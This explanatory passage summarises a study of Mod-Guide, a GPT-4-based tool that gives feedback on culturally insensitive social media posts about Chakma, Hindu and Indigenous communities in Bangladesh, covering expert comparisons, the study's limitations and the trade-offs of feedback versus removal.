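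Two experts, one from each community, compared GPT-4's answers with and without the collection for ten posts. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakma live, that they knew nothing. Without the collection, GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in the post. With it, GPT-4 called the post dismissive and suggested a discussion. The Chakma expert considered this second answer more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 objected to an offensive name for Indigenous people but missed a sexual obscenity aimed at Indigenous women, both with and without the collection.

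The test was easier than real moderation because the posts came from the same collection that Mod-Guide searched, so it could find the participants' explanation of the post it was judging. Participants had also called every test post insensitive, so the study could not measure how often Mod-Guide would criticise a harmless comment.

Fifteen people then chose the most useful of the answers that GPT-4 gave in five roles. Bengali majority and Indigenous participants made different choices. The study detected no difference between religions, but with so few people it could easily have missed one. It also did not test whether authors would rewrite their posts after reading the feedback.

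Mistaken feedback harms an author much less than mistaken removal does. The post about the army expresses a political opinion, and deleting it could silence one side of a dispute. If Mod-Guide's feedback on the post is unfair, the author can ignore it. But feedback does not protect the people under attack if the author posts the comment anyway, so a site would still need to remove threats and open hatred.

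The work also depends on the people it is meant to protect, who have to keep reading and explaining the remarks that hurt them. Das and colleagues accept that these people may disagree with one another. The Hindu expert noted that some schools of Hinduism reject idol worship, though he still considered it insensitive for outsiders to tell Hindus to stop. Most of the Hindu participants came from disadvantaged castes, and members of dominant castes might have explained the same posts differently.
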